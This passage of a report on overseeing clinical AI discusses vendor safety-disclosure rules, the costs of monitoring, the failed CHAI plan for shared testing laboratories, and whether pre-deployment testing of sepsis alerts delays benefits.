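Staff are far more likely to report a false alarm than a missed case, because when a model fails to flag a septic patient, the nurse sees no alert. Hospitals that review sepsis deaths could identify missed cases with little extra work by recording the model's score in the hours before the patient became ill. For TruDi, counting the operations that used it would let investigators work out an injury rate.

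### What the vendor should do before release

The checks described so far rely on hospitals to discover what a vendor's staff may already know. Norden's warnings reached IBM's managers a year before STAT made them public. Three rules would have made that delay much harder.

Doctors and nurses who check the product should report to a safety chief who answers to the board, with no pay or bonus tied to sales. Before each new version ships, a named executive should respond in writing to every open safety finding. The executive may fix the fault, restrict the product or accept the risk, but must give reasons. The company should also have to tell every customer about a serious finding within a fixed time, such as 30 days, whether or not it has a fix.

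Applied to Norden's slides, the written decision might have looked like this:

| Finding | An adequate answer |
| --- | --- |
| Watson recommended bevacizumab for a patient with severe bleeding | Block the drug for such patients and retest the lung cancer module before release |
| Nobody consulted a statistician about how many training cases were needed | Set a minimum for each cancer and withdraw modules that fall short |
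| Some advice differed from national guidelines | Correct it, or label it on the screen as MSK's preference |
| Doctors at customer hospitals found the product of no use in treating patients | Tell other customers and stop using those hospitals in advertising |

Even if IBM's executives had signed weak answers and carried on, the record would show who knew of each fault and why they thought the product could stay on sale. An executive may also think longer about a bleeding patient when he or she has to sign a statement than when watching a slide presentation.

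Experience with drugs and devices partly supports these rules. Independent boards monitor the results of many drug trials while the company that makes the drug does not see them. Doctors widely prescribed two drugs, encainide and flecainide, to heart patients in the belief that they prevented deaths. In 1989, one such board found that trial patients on these drugs were dying more often than patients on a placebo. The part of the trial testing them was then stopped. The board could detect the extra deaths because patients had been assigned at random, but a vendor's reviewers rarely have evidence that clear.

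A duty to disclose faults can fail if a company expects no consequences for staying silent. Guidant, an American maker of implanted defibrillators, found in 2002 that one of its models could short-circuit. It corrected new units but did not tell doctors until 2005, after a 21-year-old patient had died. The company later pleaded guilty to criminal charges for withholding information from the FDA. The law already required it to report such faults, so a similar rule for software would need inspections or real penalties to enforce it.

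England's health service has rules close to the first two. A supplier of health software must appoint a registered clinician as its clinical safety officer and keep a written record of hazards and how it has dealt with them. Hospitals have a matching duty, and the hospital that tested chest X-ray software in a silent run used the results in its safety case. But these standards already existed when David Watkins was posting the errors made by Babylon's chatbot, and he still spent years trying to get those errors fixed. A safety officer employed by the company may be unable or unwilling to overrule its managers.

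### What the checks cost

Estimates of the cost vary widely, partly because they cover different work. Stanford's staff spent 115 hours auditing two models for fairness and reliability, according to KFF Health News. At $100 an hour, that would be less than $6,000 per model. But the audit took eight to ten months, so most of that time must have been spent on something other than the audit work.

Continuous oversight is much more expensive. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), said that one of the country's best-resourced hospitals was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. Anderson did not name the hospital or explain what the money bought. Some of it may have paid for staff the hospital would have needed anyway. Natarajan and colleagues report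 that at another academic health system, the note-writing software appeared to add no cost per user, but a team of ten installed and supported it for 2,400 clinicians.

The review *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* found that conventional cost-effectiveness models often omit the cost of retraining and monitoring, so the reported savings can be too high. A hospital that approves a purchase based on those figures may have no money set aside for checking the product.

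In a 2025 survey of 233 health system leaders described by HFMA, an association of hospital finance managers, more than 80% said they lacked the resources to implement AI, and 38% said they had a comprehensive AI strategy but no established structure for governing it. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, concludes that most hospitals lack the resources to govern AI adequately, and says staff turnover makes the problem worse.

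Not using the technology partly protects the poorest hospitals. Chang and colleagues found that in 2024, 37% of independent hospitals had predictive models, compared with 86% of those in a larger system. But half of the smallest rural hospitals, those with fewer than 25 beds, had them. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year and Michigan's sepsis rate would see 66 cases a year, so a silent run would need 18 months to reach 100 cases, which is too long to be practical.

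Even large hospitals may struggle to validate AI. Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, said he did not believe "a single health system" in the country could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. This was too pessimistic if he meant testing a model's accuracy, which Michigan had done three years earlier, but closer to the truth if he was referring to continuously reviewing dozens of changing models.

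### Shared testing laboratories

By pooling their cases, twenty hospitals with 1,000 admissions each could collect 100 sepsis cases in four weeks, instead of the 18 months one hospital would need alone. They could also share one statistician. The pooled result would not show how the model performed at each hospital, but it would be far better than no test.

In late 2023, CHAI's leaders proposed a more ambitious check, a national network of about 30 laboratories that would test products on patient data from different parts of the country. CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* describes the laboratories as independent and certified. The Biden administration supported the idea, and by August 2024 about 32 organisations were interested in running one.

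The hardest question was who would pay for testing. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* describes an October 2024 CHAI meeting where some participants feared that a vendor that paid for a test would expect approval. If hospitals paid, the quality of the test would depend on their budgets. A doctor from a large academic hospital suggested splitting the cost. Another participant proposed that ten well-funded health systems do the first tests and publish the results for everyone else, though those systems' patients might have little in common with a rural clinic's.

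The laboratories would also have tested competitors' products, since likely hosts included academic hospitals that develop their own models. Vendors worried about handing their secrets to a competitor. CHAI's members included Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Its founding health systems had pledged $1.25 million, and some start-ups shared revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. Two senior federal health officials sat on its board, without votes, until July 2024. *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*, in Healthcare IT News, covers a letter in which Republican members of Congress objected to fee-based laboratories, citing conflicts of interest.

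The plan collapsed in early 2025 before a national network existed. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that hospitals turned out to be more interested in monitoring products after installation than in testing them before purchase. CHAI now promotes companies that help hospitals with this monitoring. One partner, BeeKeeper AI, offers something close to the original idea by testing vendors' heart failure models on data from two medical schools.

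In October 2025, deputy health secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA commissioner Marty Makary attacked the whole approach in a Washington Examiner article, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They accused large technology companies and hospital systems of using CHAI to regulate competing start-ups, and refused to make taxpayers fund such laboratories.

Critics of the proposed laboratories were right that a company should not judge its rivals' products. But they were objecting to who would run the laboratories, not to independent testing, and they offered no other way for a small hospital to find out whether a model works. The conflicts of interest are manageable. Vendors and hospitals could pay into a common fund, and an administrator could assign each product to a laboratory whose host sells nothing similar. If laboratories had to publish every result, a vendor would gain little from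 being assigned a lenient one.

### Would the delay cost lives?

Extensive checks can do harm if they delay a tool that works. Suppose an alert would prevent one death in every 100 sepsis cases, which would be an excellent result. At Michigan's rate of eight cases a day, each month of delay would result in two or three preventable deaths. Over Stanford's eight to ten months, that would add up to about 20 to 25.

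A short test is much easier to justify. If the hospital expects to use the alert for five years, a one-month delay loses less than 2% of the total benefit. The test makes up for that loss if it improves the alert even slightly, for instance by leading the hospital to choose a more suitable threshold or send alerts to someone with time to answer them. The gain is far larger if the test shows that the alert is useless, since nurses would otherwise spend five years answering it.

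Much of the work need not cause delay. The hospital can do the silent run while it trains staff and decides who will respond to the alert. It could then switch the alert on in a few wards at a time, in random order, and compare them with the wards still waiting. If the alert worked, patients in the first wards would benefit straight away, as patients in the MetroHealth trial did.

The checks should also depend on what could go wrong. A model that predicts missed appointments may need only a quick accuracy check. In an epidemic, a hospital might reasonably start using a promising alert and test it during use. Neither exception would have covered Watson for Oncology. Some of its users already had doctors to choose treatments, while others, as in Mongolia, relied on the software so heavily that an undetected fault would have been especially dangerous.
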